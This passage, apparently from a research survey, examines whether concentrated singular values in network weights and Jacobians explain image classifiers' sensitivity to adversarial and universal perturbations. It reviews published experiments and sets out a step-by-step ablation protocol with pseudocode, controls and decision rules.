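For the 1,000 × 1,000 matrices used as examples earlier, the expected shares are:

| Singular values | Share along v₁ | Share in the first 20 directions |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1% | 2% |
| Random matrix | 0.4% | 7% |
| One of 10 and 999 of 1 | 9% | 11% |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 13% | 48% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 61% | 97% |

A random direction would have 0.1% of its squared length along v₁ and 2% in the first 20 singular directions, as in the top row. Concentrating the singular values therefore makes gradient-based attacks align more closely with the dominant directions, even if nothing else about the network changes.

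High alignment alone does not show harm. In the example matrix with singular values 10 and 1, the gradient of the difference between the two scores has 99% of its squared length along v₁ for every input. But of the two inputs compared earlier, one needed a perturbation about as long as itself to reach the decision boundary, while the other needed one only a tenth as long.

In a trained network, g does have preferred directions. If u₁ shifts all the class scores equally, as in the earlier example, the gradient has no component along v₁. Dividing the gradient's squared alignment with each v by the square of its singular value separates the effect of g from that of the singular values. The result is proportional to (u·g)², which depends on how the rest of the network uses that output direction. If it is about the same for every direction, the singular values alone explain why the attack aligns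 more with some directions than others.

The shape of the first layer also affects how much of an attack lies in the top singular directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random perturbation has about 0.65% of its squared length in any 20 fixed directions. But if the first layer has only 400 outputs, the gradient lies entirely within the 400 input directions that the layer doesn't map to zero. It then has 5% of its squared length in 20 of them even if all the singular values are equal, and about 9% in the top 20 if the weights are random. An attack on an untrained layer can therefore have 13 times as much of its squared length in the top 20 directions as a random perturbation does.

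Repeated steps can strengthen the alignment with v₁. If the attacker wants to move the output as far as possible, regardless of direction, each step multiplies the perturbation by W and then by Wᵀ. This is the power iteration that Yoshida and Miyato used to find the largest singular value. For the matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, one step from a random start puts 91% of the perturbation's squared length along v₁, and a second puts more than 99.99% there.

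Ordinary attacks increase the classification loss instead, so the loss determines the output direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, that direction is always the difference between the two scores. The gradient therefore has the same direction at every step, and taking more steps doesn't align the perturbation more closely with the dominant singular direction.

### Attacks on networks with concentrated weights

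Barsbey and colleagues examined alignment in more detail in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with one hidden layer of 400 units. They trained one without a nuclear norm penalty and the other with a penalty of strength 0.05. For each adversarial perturbation a, they calculated its cosine similarity with the first 20 right singular vectors of the weight matrix:

ρᵢ = vᵢ·a / ‖a‖

The square of ρᵢ is the share of the perturbation's squared length along vᵢ. Across 100 perturbations for each network, attacks on the unpenalised network used all 20 directions, while attacks on the concentrated network mostly used a few strong ones.

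The proposed mechanism predicts this pattern, but the algebra alone also predicts it for any two networks whose singular values differ in this way. Barsbey and colleagues did not compare the alignments with the level that the singular values alone would produce. The result therefore confirms that the attacks followed high-gain directions, but not that those directions matter more to the network's decisions than others do. It also covers only the first 20 directions, and attacks on the unpenalised network may have had most of their length in other directions.

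Their other, more informative measurement divided the change that the attack caused in the hidden layer by the layer's response to the clean image, both before ReLU (‖Wa‖/‖Wx‖) and after it. Both ratios were larger in the concentrated network. In the digit classifier, the ratio after ReLU also grew as the penalty got stronger.

For images and perturbations of fixed length, a larger ratio means a larger relative gain, which a dominant singular value alone does not guarantee. In these small networks, concentration evidently amplified the attacks more than the images. This measurement on real inputs was missing from the simple account of the mechanism, but it covers only one hidden layer.

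Barsbey and colleagues also followed two attacks step by step on the concentrated network. PGD, which uses the network's gradients, aligned strongly with v₁ and had converged by the sixth step. NES, which uses only the network's outputs, also reached the vulnerable directions but took about 200 steps.

At each step, NES tries many small random perturbations and averages them, giving more weight to those that raise the loss most. This average estimates the gradient, so an attacker doesn't need to know the weights to find a dominant direction. With 50 random perturbations per step and 3,072 inputs, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would be about 0.13, which helps explain why NES is slow. Because NES approximates the same gradient that PGD computes, its success is not independent evidence that the dominant direction is harmful.

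Several of these figures illustrate single examples rather than measurements across a test set. The PGD run uses one image, and the NES plot also appears to follow one attack. A plot of a perturbation aligned mainly with v₁, v₄ and v₁₄ and a picture of decision boundaries in the two kinds of network are each based on one example too. The comparison of 100 perturbations per network is stronger evidence.

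### Weight directions and Jacobian directions

The alignments above are with the singular directions of a weight matrix, but a deep network's gain depends on its Jacobian, whose singular directions can change from one image to the next.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* measures alignment with the Jacobian instead. The researchers, working in 2019, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten steps of PGD under an ℓ2 budget. To obtain the Jacobian of the last hidden layer at an image, they:

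1. fixed which units were active;
2. passed randomly perturbed copies of the image through the network;
3. fitted a linear map to the results.

The adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors of the trained network's Jacobian, and less with vectors further down the list. They did not align with the singular vectors of a random network. The alignment is therefore specific to the trained network, but some of it is automatic because the input gradient passes back through the same Jacobian.

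The paper also proves that an attack is exactly a power iteration on the Jacobian when it maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores, uses an unlimited step size before projecting back into the budget, and stays so close to the image that no ReLU unit switches on or off. The measured attacks used the ordinary classification loss, so the theorem does not guarantee their alignment. It does suggest why FGSM can miss the most sensitive direction. FGSM makes only one backward pass, starting from an output direction that the loss sets, which need not be the dominant one.

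As the attack budget grew, the perturbations aligned less with the dominant singular vector at the clean image. A larger perturbation switches more units on or off, so the Jacobian at the clean image describes the network's response less accurately. The attack may still have followed the dominant directions of the Jacobians at later points on its path, which can differ from the Jacobian at the clean image. In the ordinarily trained network, the largest singular value of the Jacobian rose as the input moved away from the clean image.

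Alignment was higher after adversarial training, even though that training made the networks much more robust. The training reduced the singular values of the Jacobian and made the networks closer to linear around each image, so the dominant direction at an image stayed relevant farther from that image. High alignment can therefore occur in robust networks as well as fragile ones.

The same experiments also compared two penalties on the largest singular value. One, from Yoshida and Miyato, applied to each weight matrix, and the other applied to the Jacobian at each training image. The researchers tuned both to cost about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training did, with these results:

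| Training | Clean accuracy | Effect on Jacobian singular values | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Baseline | Low |
| Weight-matrix penalty | 81.5% | Almost none | Little improvement |
| Jacobian penalty | 84.6% | Large reduction | Similar to adversarial training |
| Adversarial (ℓ2) | 83.6% | Large reduction | High |

Using a penalty to shrink the top singular value of each weight matrix had little effect on the network's gain around real images. The network used batch normalisation, which can undo such shrinkage, so the penalty might work better without it. Still, the result suggests that the dominant directions of the weights are not a reliable guide to those of the whole network.

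### One perturbation for many images

If a few singular directions of the first weight matrix dominate, a perturbation along one of them shifts the first layer's pre-ReLU output by the same large amount for every image. Such a network should be vulnerable to universal perturbations, each of which causes errors on many inputs. Dominant directions of the Jacobian suggest the same vulnerability only if different images share them.

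A universal perturbation has to push every image the same way, so even one along a shared direction can fail to fool some images. For the example matrix, subtracting 0.31v₁ changes the decision for the earlier input of length 0.3 along v₁ but moves the input of length 3 along v₂ further into its own class.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first showed how easily a single perturbation, added to many different images, fools large image networks. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and adds to the perturbation whenever it fails to change an image's label. Each addition is the smallest that changes the label, and the algorithm then shrinks the total back to a size limit. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 other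 images, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changed) was between 78% and 94% for six networks.

Images from many classes received the same few wrong labels. In GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, the most common wrong labels formed separate groups, and most classes in a group shared a single target. One would expect this if the perturbation pushes all images in a common direction towards the same classes.

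However, there is more than one such direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by reordering the images, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. If all five had lain almost entirely along one dominant direction, their similarities would have been close to 1 or −1. They could still share a weaker component. Two otherwise unrelated perturbations would have a similarity of 0.1 if each had a tenth of its squared length along the same direction, with the same sign.

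Training a network against known universal perturbations leaves it vulnerable to new ones. After five more epochs in which half the training images carried one of ten such perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76% of images, down from 94%. Perturbations computed for VGG-19 also fooled every other tested network on more than half the images. The sensitive directions therefore can't all be specific to one network's weights, and common features of the training data probably contribute to them.

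These perturbations were built to change labels, so they do not show that high gain is why they worked. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tested the link between gain and label changes by choosing perturbations for their gain alone. They took a hidden layer's Jacobian at each of 64 images, stacked the 64 matrices, and searched for the one perturbation with the largest combined effect. The search used no labels or classification loss. Storing the stacked matrix could take about 30 terabytes, so they used a form of power iteration that only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors.

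Stacking the Jacobians gives more weight to directions that images share. Suppose each of the 64 Jacobians has one singular value of 10 and the rest are 1. The largest singular value of the stacked matrix is 80 if all of them have the same dominant direction, but 12.8 if their dominant directions are all perpendicular.

The best perturbation fooled VGG-19 on slightly over 60% of 50,000 images, with the same pixel limit of 10. Computing a perturbation from only 16 images was enough to reach 56%. This is stronger evidence than alignment, because a direction chosen only for its effect on a hidden layer changed most predictions. But Khrulkov and Oseledets used ordinary networks and did not measure how concentrated the weights were. They also measured the input change by its largest pixel and the response by a norm close to its largest entry, so their "singular vectors" generalise the usual ones.

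The size of the gain was a poor predictor of the damage, as these results for perturbations computed from four layers show:

| Layer | VGG-16 gain | VGG-16 fooling rate | VGG-19 gain | VGG-19 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

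In both networks, the layer with the smallest gain gave the most effective perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks with larger gains are generally easier to fool. ResNet50 fits this pattern, with its lower gains and 44% fooling rate, but the comparison in the table does not, because VGG-16 has the larger gain in every layer but not consistently the higher fooling rate. Absolute gains may not be comparable between layers, since the clean signal grows along with the perturbation. The VGG-19 perturbation also fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own perturbations did, so the direction with the highest gain in a network's hidden layer is not necessarily the most damaging.

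Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, later found weaker effects in many networks. They repeated the method on nine ImageNet networks, using 256 images and searching for the best layer in each network. Fooling rates ranged from 13% for EfficientNetB3 to 50% for ResNet101, with 26% for a vision transformer. A universal attack that directly increased the classification loss, using the same number of images, did worse on all nine, with rates of 8% to 19%. Kuvshinova and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the small number of images. High-gain directions can evidently be used to find universal perturbations from few images, but how well these work depends heavily on the network.

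Barsbey and colleagues varied how concentrated the weights were, which none of these experiments did, and contrasted concentration with scale. Doubling every singular value doubles the gain in all directions, which could make each image easier to attack without making the attacks on different images more alike. Concentration, by contrast, should create directions that many images share. They therefore predicted that both changes would make networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only concentration would make them vulnerable to universal ones.

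They tested this by comparing the earlier fully connected networks, which had increasing Frobenius norms, with networks whose weights they concentrated in a few rows at a fixed norm. Both changes reduced robustness to ordinary attacks, but only row concentration reduced robustness to universal perturbations. The pattern was the same in ResNet18.

Training ResNet18 networks on universal perturbations instead of ordinary adversarial examples greatly reduced the spread among the largest terms, which suggests that the networks had learned to rely less on a few dominant ones.

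Barsbey and colleagues report this contrast for rows but not for singular values. There is reason to expect a similar outcome for singular values. If one row w is much larger than the others, the matrix has a dominant singular direction close to w, and the ℓ∞ perturbation that most changes that row's output follows the signs of w and is the same for every image. However, the experiment does not cover dominant singular directions that arise without a dominant row.

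### Low-rank structure in the perturbation itself

Perturbations can also be "low-rank" in a sense unrelated to the weights. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument and a measurement, which use different matrices.

The Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the image has one row per class, so with C classes its rank is at most C. Every gradient of the loss is a combination of these rows, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If the network is linear around the image, the shortest perturbation that makes two classes tie is a multiple of the difference between their rows. The limit of C dimensions comes from the number of classes, so it holds even if every weight matrix has equal singular values. It applies only to a single attack step, because the Jacobian can change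 between steps and the total perturbation can leave the original space.

Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and measured how much its singular values changed under attack. Across 1,000 images per setting, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of bird photographs. They conclude that the perturbations are low-rank. But no singular value of the image can change by more than the perturbation's spectral norm, so a small full-rank perturbation could also leave many of them almost unchanged. Measuring the singular values of the perturbation itself would test the conclusion more directly.

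Query-based attacks become more efficient when they search only a small set of likely directions supplied by a reference network. This adds to the evidence that different networks share sensitive directions, but it does not link those directions to concentrated weights.

Two linear classifiers show that the rank of the perturbation image and the rank of the weights are independent. In the first, each class score is the sum of the pixels in a different column of the image. All the singular values of the weight matrix are equal, but the shortest attack changes two columns, each by a constant amount, so the perturbation image has rank one. In the second, one class score is the sum of the pixels on the diagonal, and the other is the negative of that sum. The weight matrix has rank one, but the attack changes the whole diagonal, so the perturbation of a 32 × 32 image has rank 32.

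## How to test whether dominant directions cause the sensitivity

To test whether dominant singular directions cause a network's sensitivity, a researcher has to change those directions, leave the rest of the network alone and see how the errors change. This is needed because attacks can follow the dominant directions even when the errors have another cause. The directions can be necessary for the sensitivity, sufficient for it, or both. They are necessary if small attacks mostly fail once they can no longer use those directions. They are sufficient if perturbations confined to them cause most of the errors, and if giving a robust network the same concentrated singular values makes it fragile.

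### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Dominant directions | Lowering the top singular values helps more than an equally large cut elsewhere in the matrix. |
| Overall scale | An equally large cut anywhere helps as much, and restoring the Frobenius norm cancels the benefit. |
| Interlayer alignment | Robustness follows the Jacobian's top gain, even among networks whose layers have the same singular values. |
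| Small margins | The shortest successful perturbation shrinks by about the same factor in every set of directions. |
| Normalisation | Networks with equal singular values are sensitive too, at inputs where a normalisation layer divides by a small number. |
| Directions the data do not use | Attacks do most damage where real inputs barely vary, whatever the singular values there. |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network, so the test has to measure how much each contributes. It also needs a comparison network with a flat singular value spectrum, because some sensitivity is present even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights.

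### Step 1: measure spectra, Jacobians and margins

The test compares two groups of networks with the same architecture and the same Frobenius norm in each layer, one trained with a nuclear norm penalty and one without. The experimenter merges any batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, balances the hidden units, and records each layer's singular values. Before running any attack, the experimenter also fixes k, the number of singular directions counted as dominant, for example by counting the singular values above the range of a random matrix of the same size and scale.

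Dividing a test image's margin by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the image estimates the distance to the nearest error. Recording both the margin and the gradient length for each image shows whether a short distance comes from a small margin or a large gradient.

Power iteration gives the Jacobian's top gain. Its Frobenius norm comes from random vectors r whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability, through an identity that the random-weights proof also uses:

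(Frobenius norm of J)² = average of ‖Jr‖²

The identity holds because the product of two different entries of r averages to zero, while the square of each entry is always 1. We can compute the Jacobian's stable rank from the two measurements without storing the matrix.

### Step 2: confine the attack to chosen directions

The next step is to compare attacks of equal Euclidean length in different subspaces (sets of directions). This pseudocode is for the first layer, whose right singular vectors are directions in the image itself.

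```
for each network:
    V = right singular vectors of layer 1, largest singular value first
    subspaces:
        all           every input direction
        top           first k columns of V
        without_top   everything perpendicular to the first k columns
        random        k random directions                    (20 draws)
        without_rand  everything perpendicular to each draw  (20 draws)
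    for each subspace S, with P the projection onto S:
        for each correctly classified image x with label y:
            for each of 5 random starts a in S, no longer than the budget:
                repeat 100 times:
                    g = P · gradient of loss(x + a, y)
                    if g = 0: stop
                    a = a + step · g / length(g)
                    if length(a) > budget: shrink a to the budget
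                record an error if the label of x + a is wrong
        damage[S] = share of images with an error from any start
```

The attack has to search each subspace from scratch, because deleting a component from a finished perturbation shows only that this perturbation depended on it. Another perturbation might succeed without that component. Clipping pixels to their valid range would push the perturbation out of its subspace, so this test leaves pixels unclipped. If the layer maps many input directions to zero, the random directions should come from the ones it does not, or the control will be too weak.

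In a linear example of this comparison, a layer has 100 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. A weighted sum of its outputs, the score, decides between two classes, and the weight vector has length 1. The table gives the length of the shortest input perturbation that brings a score of 3 to zero.

| Classifier's weight on u₁ | All directions | v₁ only | Without v₁ | One random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
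| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 0 | 3.0 | Impossible | 3.0 | 30 |

In the first row, a perturbation along the dominant direction v₁ changes the score by 10 × 0.6 = 6 per unit of length, so a length of 0.5 is enough. The other 99 directions together change it by at most 0.8 per unit, so v₁ is necessary and sufficient for small attacks. In the middle row, v₁ is seven times better than a random direction, but an attacker who can't use it does just as well with the other 99. In the last row, v₁ has no effect. All three rows have the same weight matrix, so you can't distinguish them by its singular values.

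The closest published experiment is in Johnson and Rim's *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026). For each image, they used a digit classifier's weights and its pattern of active units to calculate fewer than ten sensitive directions of the whole network. Adversarial perturbations of up to a tenth of the image's norm fooled the network on 28.01% of images. Removing the sensitive directions from the perturbations cut this to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

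Most of those perturbations therefore needed the sensitive directions. The directions were much less effective alone. Steps along one direction at a time fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors, but these steps were up to three times the attack's maximum length. At that maximum, accuracy fell by only 0.64 percentage points. Combining several sensitive directions might work better. Johnson and Rim also removed components from finished perturbations, and their directions are those of the whole network at one image. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a small sensitive subspace, but does not link it to concentrated singular values.

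Evidence from larger models suggests that the weakest directions matter more than the dominant ones. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked three models that describe images. They measured how much of each layer's input lay along its ten strongest and ten weakest right singular vectors. In two of the feed-forward matrices, the attack increased the share along the weakest vectors, while the share along the strongest stayed the same or fell. Attention layers showed no such trend. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack designed to push these inputs towards the weakest directions did much more damage than one designed to push them towards the strongest.

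These measurements combine the signal and the perturbation in a layer's input. An attack could succeed by shifting the signal into directions that the layer barely transmits. This would raise the relative gain of any remaining error without using a dominant direction. To distinguish this effect from ordinary amplification, an experimenter can record the change caused by the attack separately from the clean signal and follow both through the layer.

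### Step 3: lower the top singular values

Confining the attack leaves the network unchanged, while editing the weights is a way to test whether the size of the top singular values matters. In the pseudocode, "energy" means the squared Frobenius norm.

```
U, s, V = singular value decomposition of W
rest = sum of s[i]² for i > k
for t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1:
    new = copy of s
    for i = 1 to k:
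        new[i] = (1 − t) · s[i] + t · s[k+1]
    E = sum of s[i]² − new[i]²               (energy removed)
    versions:
        top      U · diag(new) · Vᵀ
        others   multiply s[i] for i > k by √(1 − E / rest)
        random   shrink randomly chosen s[i] with i > k
                 until their energy has fallen by E      (20 draws)
        uniform  multiply all of W by √(1 − E / energy of W)
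    skip "others" and "random" if E > rest
    for each version, with and without restoring the Frobenius norm:
        measure clean accuracy, margins and Jacobian gain
        attack the edited network from scratch
```

The clean signal can also pass through the dominant direction, so the edit can help one image and harm another. For example, suppose the classifier from the first row of the previous table gives inputs P and Q the same score of 3. P gets its whole score through v₁, and Q gets its whole score through the other 99 directions. The table below gives the shortest successful perturbation for each input.

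| Singular values | Input P | Input Q |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10, 99 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top value lowered to 5 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Same energy removed from the other 99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Top value lowered to 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Lowering the top singular value to 1 makes Q six times harder to attack and P easier. If most images resembled P, capping the top singular values would reduce robust accuracy even though the dominant direction carries nearly all of the attack. Capping did reduce robust accuracy in the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 of Goldblum and colleagues. Because the average over a test set can hide the effect, it helps to sort the images by how much of their score passes through the top k directions.

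Restoring the Frobenius norm does not change any decisions in this example, or in any ReLU network without biases, skip connections or normalisation. The versions with and without the restored norm should therefore agree in these networks, which is a useful check on the code. In other networks, a difference between the two versions shows how much the layer's scale contributes.

Removing the top singular values is likely to reduce clean accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) deleted half of the singular values in every matrix, and the networks that kept the top half stayed close to full performance. Shrinking the top values in small steps is therefore more informative than removing them completely.

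A first-order estimate from *Zero Sum SVD* (2026), a compression method, can help choose which directions to test before any full run. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to a singular value σ, setting σ to zero changes the loss by about −σg. One could calculate this change for both clean and attacked images. For example, if σ = 10 and the slope is −0.001 for clean images and 0.05 for attacked ones, removing the direction should raise the clean loss by about 0.01 and lower the attacked loss by about 0.5. The estimate is unreliable for large cuts, so it can't show on its own whether these directions cause the sensitivity.

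*Confidence Without Cause* is a good template for the controls. In it, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied physics problems in which an irrelevant detail made a language model less confident of the right answer. They switched off four attention heads and measured how much confidence came back, as a fraction of what was lost. The average was 1.870, compared with 0.021 for 20 random perturbations of the same size at the same place. The average is above 1 because the edit often overcorrected, and it was 0.969 when they capped each problem at 1. They also edited a different layer, substituted activations from other problems and checked 40 further problems for damage.

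### Step 4: exchange the singular values of two networks

Lowering the largest singular values can show that they are necessary for the sensitivity. To test sufficiency, we can swap singular values between matching layers of a network with a concentrated spectrum and one with a flat spectrum. Each layer keeps its own singular vectors and receives the other layer's singular values in rank order, rescaled to preserve its original Frobenius norm. If concentration causes the sensitivity, the originally flat network should become fragile and the originally concentrated one more robust.

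Completely exchanging the singular values will probably ruin both networks, because each layer was trained with the others at their original singular values. A partial exchange is safer. For example, if a singular value is 10 in one network and 2.5 in the other, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 5. The test should use only exchanges that preserve clean accuracy.

In a related experiment, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, swapped singular vectors and singular values between stages of fine-tuning in two language models. Long fine-tuning on a card game had reduced the models' success on a version with changed rules. Restoring the earlier singular vectors for the top 20% of singular values recovered 70% to 80% of the performance on this version, while restoring the singular values had much less effect. But fine-tuning had changed the singular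 values in the attention matrices by only about 0.005 or less, so restoring them could hardly have had an effect. A proper test needs two networks with very different spectra and has to measure robustness to attack.

Training with fixed singular values avoids the mismatch between layers. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, chose the singular values of every layer in advance and trained only the singular vectors. They found that networks with very different spectra could generalise well. They measured ordinary accuracy, but attacking such networks would be perhaps the cleanest test of whether concentrated singular values are sufficient to cause sensitivity. Two groups of networks could have the same size and Frobenius norms and differ only in how concentrated their singular values are, though their margins would still need checking.

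### Step 5: apply a placebo

Rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network changes the singular values and vectors of its weight matrices but not its function, so it can serve as a control. Mason-Williams and colleagues rescale whole layers to argue that a layer's norms cannot indicate how well it is trained. Rescaling a whole layer by one factor leaves ratios such as the stable rank unchanged, so the control needs a separate factor for each hidden unit.

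To check whether the result depends on how the hidden units are scaled, one can make 20 rescaled copies of each network, drawing a factor for each hidden unit log-uniformly between 1/3 and 3. An unrestricted attack must do the same damage to every copy, apart from rounding errors. An attack confined to the top k directions may not, because rescaling changes those directions. If the comparison between top and random directions varies greatly across copies, the result reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

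Replacing a layer is a stronger check. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 digit classifiers and reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights. Many networks stayed accurate after a middle layer was reset, even though a measure of how the layer's singular values decay moved far from its trained value. They did not run attacks, but if a network's robust accuracy also stayed the same after such a reset, the dominant directions that the layer had learned could not be the cause of the network's fragility.

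### Step 6: allow for compensation, then retrain

Other parts of a network can offset an edit, even without retraining. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons, and measured the contribution of 81 directions in later layers.

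In 68 of the 81, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the strength of the core signal. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. The opposition already existed in the intact model, so weakening the core did not create it. The final normalisation layer explained at most 4.5% of the compensation.

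Suppose a dominant direction adds 10 to the score change that an attack causes, and a later direction subtracts 4 in response. Removing the dominant direction removes both effects, so the change falls by 6. This figure is correct for the robustness of the whole network, but it understates the dominant direction's own effect. Reducing the dominant direction in steps helps here, because it shows whether the later direction's response grows linearly or starts suddenly at some point.

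The top k directions need testing together as well as one at a time, because redundancy can hide the effect of removing any one of them. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), switching off eight attention heads together at one stage of training lowered a performance score by 2.80, while the effects of switching them off one at a time added up to 0.078.

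Editing the weights can also give a different result from editing the activations. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the size of either edit's effect does not limit the size of the other's. For example, suppose the sign of a score determines the decision, and a score of −1 consists of a fixed −0.6 and −0.2 from each of two components. On another input, each component contributes 1.8. Deleting one component from the weights changes the score to −0.8, and deleting both changes it to −0.6, so the decision stays the same. Replacing one component's activation with its value from the other input changes the score to 1.0 and flips the decision.

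For attacks, a second test can accompany the weight edit. While the network processes an attacked image, the experimenter replaces the part of a layer's output along u₁ to uₖ with its value for the clean image. This removes the perturbation's effect along the dominant directions and keeps the clean signal, so clean accuracy cannot fall. The experimenter then searches for a new attack with the replacement in place, and repeats the procedure with random output directions.

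Brief retraining then shows whether the effect lasts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a small network in which a permanent edit blocks some hidden directions. The blocked directions receive no gradient, and the network relearns the lost function through the remaining ones, where two features that had separate directions may end up sharing one. Regaining accuracy therefore does not show that the original directions were unimportant.

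Retraining can also affect robustness by itself. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and fine-tuned it on ordinary images, its robust accuracy fell much faster than its clean accuracy. An unedited copy and the copies with equal-energy cuts therefore have to go through the same retraining.

After retraining, the test requires measuring the singular values again and computing new attacks against every network. If the sensitivity returns together with a new dominant direction, the result is consistent with the hypothesis that dominant directions cause it. If it returns while the singular values stay flat, it has some other cause.

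### Convolutional layers, deeper layers and transformers

The full matrix of a convolutional layer is usually too large to store. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) extracts the matrix's singular values by applying the layer repeatedly, then changes them by fitting new filters to the desired outputs. The fit can fail because some sets of singular values are impossible for a convolution. For example, the singular values of a convolution with one channel and a 1 × 1 filter are all equal.

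For a test, there is no need to find new filters. One can leave the layer as it is and subtract a correction from its output:

edited output = Wx − (σ₁ − s₁)(v₁·x)u₁ − … − (σₖ − sₖ)(vₖ·x)uₖ

Here s₁ to sₖ are the new singular values. The correction is exact and requires only k pairs of vectors, but the edited layer is no longer a convolution.

The right singular vectors of a deeper layer are directions in its own input, so an attacker can reach them only through the earlier layers. Let J be the Jacobian of that input with respect to the image. A small image perturbation a changes the layer's input by Ja, and the part of this change along v is

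v·(Ja) = (Jᵀv)·a

Of all image perturbations of a given length, the one that moves the layer's input furthest along v points along Jᵀv. If Jᵀv is short, the earlier layers transmit little of the perturbation to v, so v's large singular value matters little. For k directions, one can calculate Jᵀv for each and confine the attack to the subspace spanned by the resulting vectors. This subspace differs from image to image and is accurate only for small perturbations.

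Another test uses the top right singular vectors of the whole network's Jacobian instead of analyzing individual layers, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) does for networks that predict brain responses to images. It can show whether the network has a few sensitive directions, but not whether concentrated weights produce them.

A transformer's attention matrices act in pairs, so *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes each head's query–key and value–output products instead of the separate matrices. This also removes an arbitrary choice, because multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing it in the keys changes the separate matrices but not the attention scores. The paper includes the bias terms by adding a constant 1 to each input. An attacker can't change that constant, so a robustness test should leave it out when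 computing the directions.

They also multiply each singular value by a number between 0 and 1, and train these numbers to preserve the model's outputs with as few directions as possible. If the numbers were instead trained to preserve clean outputs while making attacks fail, the same method could search for the directions that cause the sensitivity without assuming that they are the dominant ones.

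### Sample sizes and matching

Testing one network on many images measures its robustness precisely but doesn't show whether another network trained the same way would behave similarly, so the number of independently trained networks matters most. Barsbey and colleagues used at least three random seeds for their main results. With three pairs of networks, all three differences would have the same sign by chance one time in four. With six pairs, the chance is one in 32, so six is a sensible minimum, and ten or more are practical for small networks.

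About 1,000 test images per network are usually enough. If an edit changes the outcome for 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy is about one percentage point. Twenty random controls are a practical minimum. If the dominant directions were no different from random ones, there would be a one in 21 chance that editing them had a larger effect than all 20 controls.

The test should compare versions whose clean accuracy differs by no more than half a percentage point, using only images that every version classifies correctly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies a similar rule to a language model, comparing only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the edit. The paper calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than the five runs of each, because repeated runs of one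 question are not independent. Repeated attacks on one image are not independent either, so the test should resample images rather than individual attacks.

Networks with the same accuracy can still have different margins, so the results should include the length of the shortest successful perturbation for each image, alongside the margin and gradient from step 1. For attacks with a fixed budget, the budget should be one that lets the unrestricted attack fool the unedited network on about half the images. At much larger budgets, nearly any subspace will contain a successful attack.

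### Decision rules

Experimenters should set the thresholds before running the attacks, because choosing them afterwards would make almost any result look favourable. "Most" in the table could mean at least half of the errors that the unrestricted attack causes, and "few" could mean less than a tenth, though these values are conventions.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Attacks without the top k directions cause few errors, those without k random directions still cause most, and lowering the top singular values helps more than equal-energy cuts | Supports necessity |
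| Attacks within the top k directions cause most errors, those within k random directions cause few, and concentrated singular values make a flat network fragile | Supports sufficiency |
| Attacks within the top k directions beat random ones, but attacks without them also cause most errors | Dominant directions contribute but are not necessary |
| Attacks within the top k directions do no better than random ones, and lowering the top singular values does not help | Supports neither |
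| Equal-energy cuts help as much as lowering the top singular values | Points to scale |
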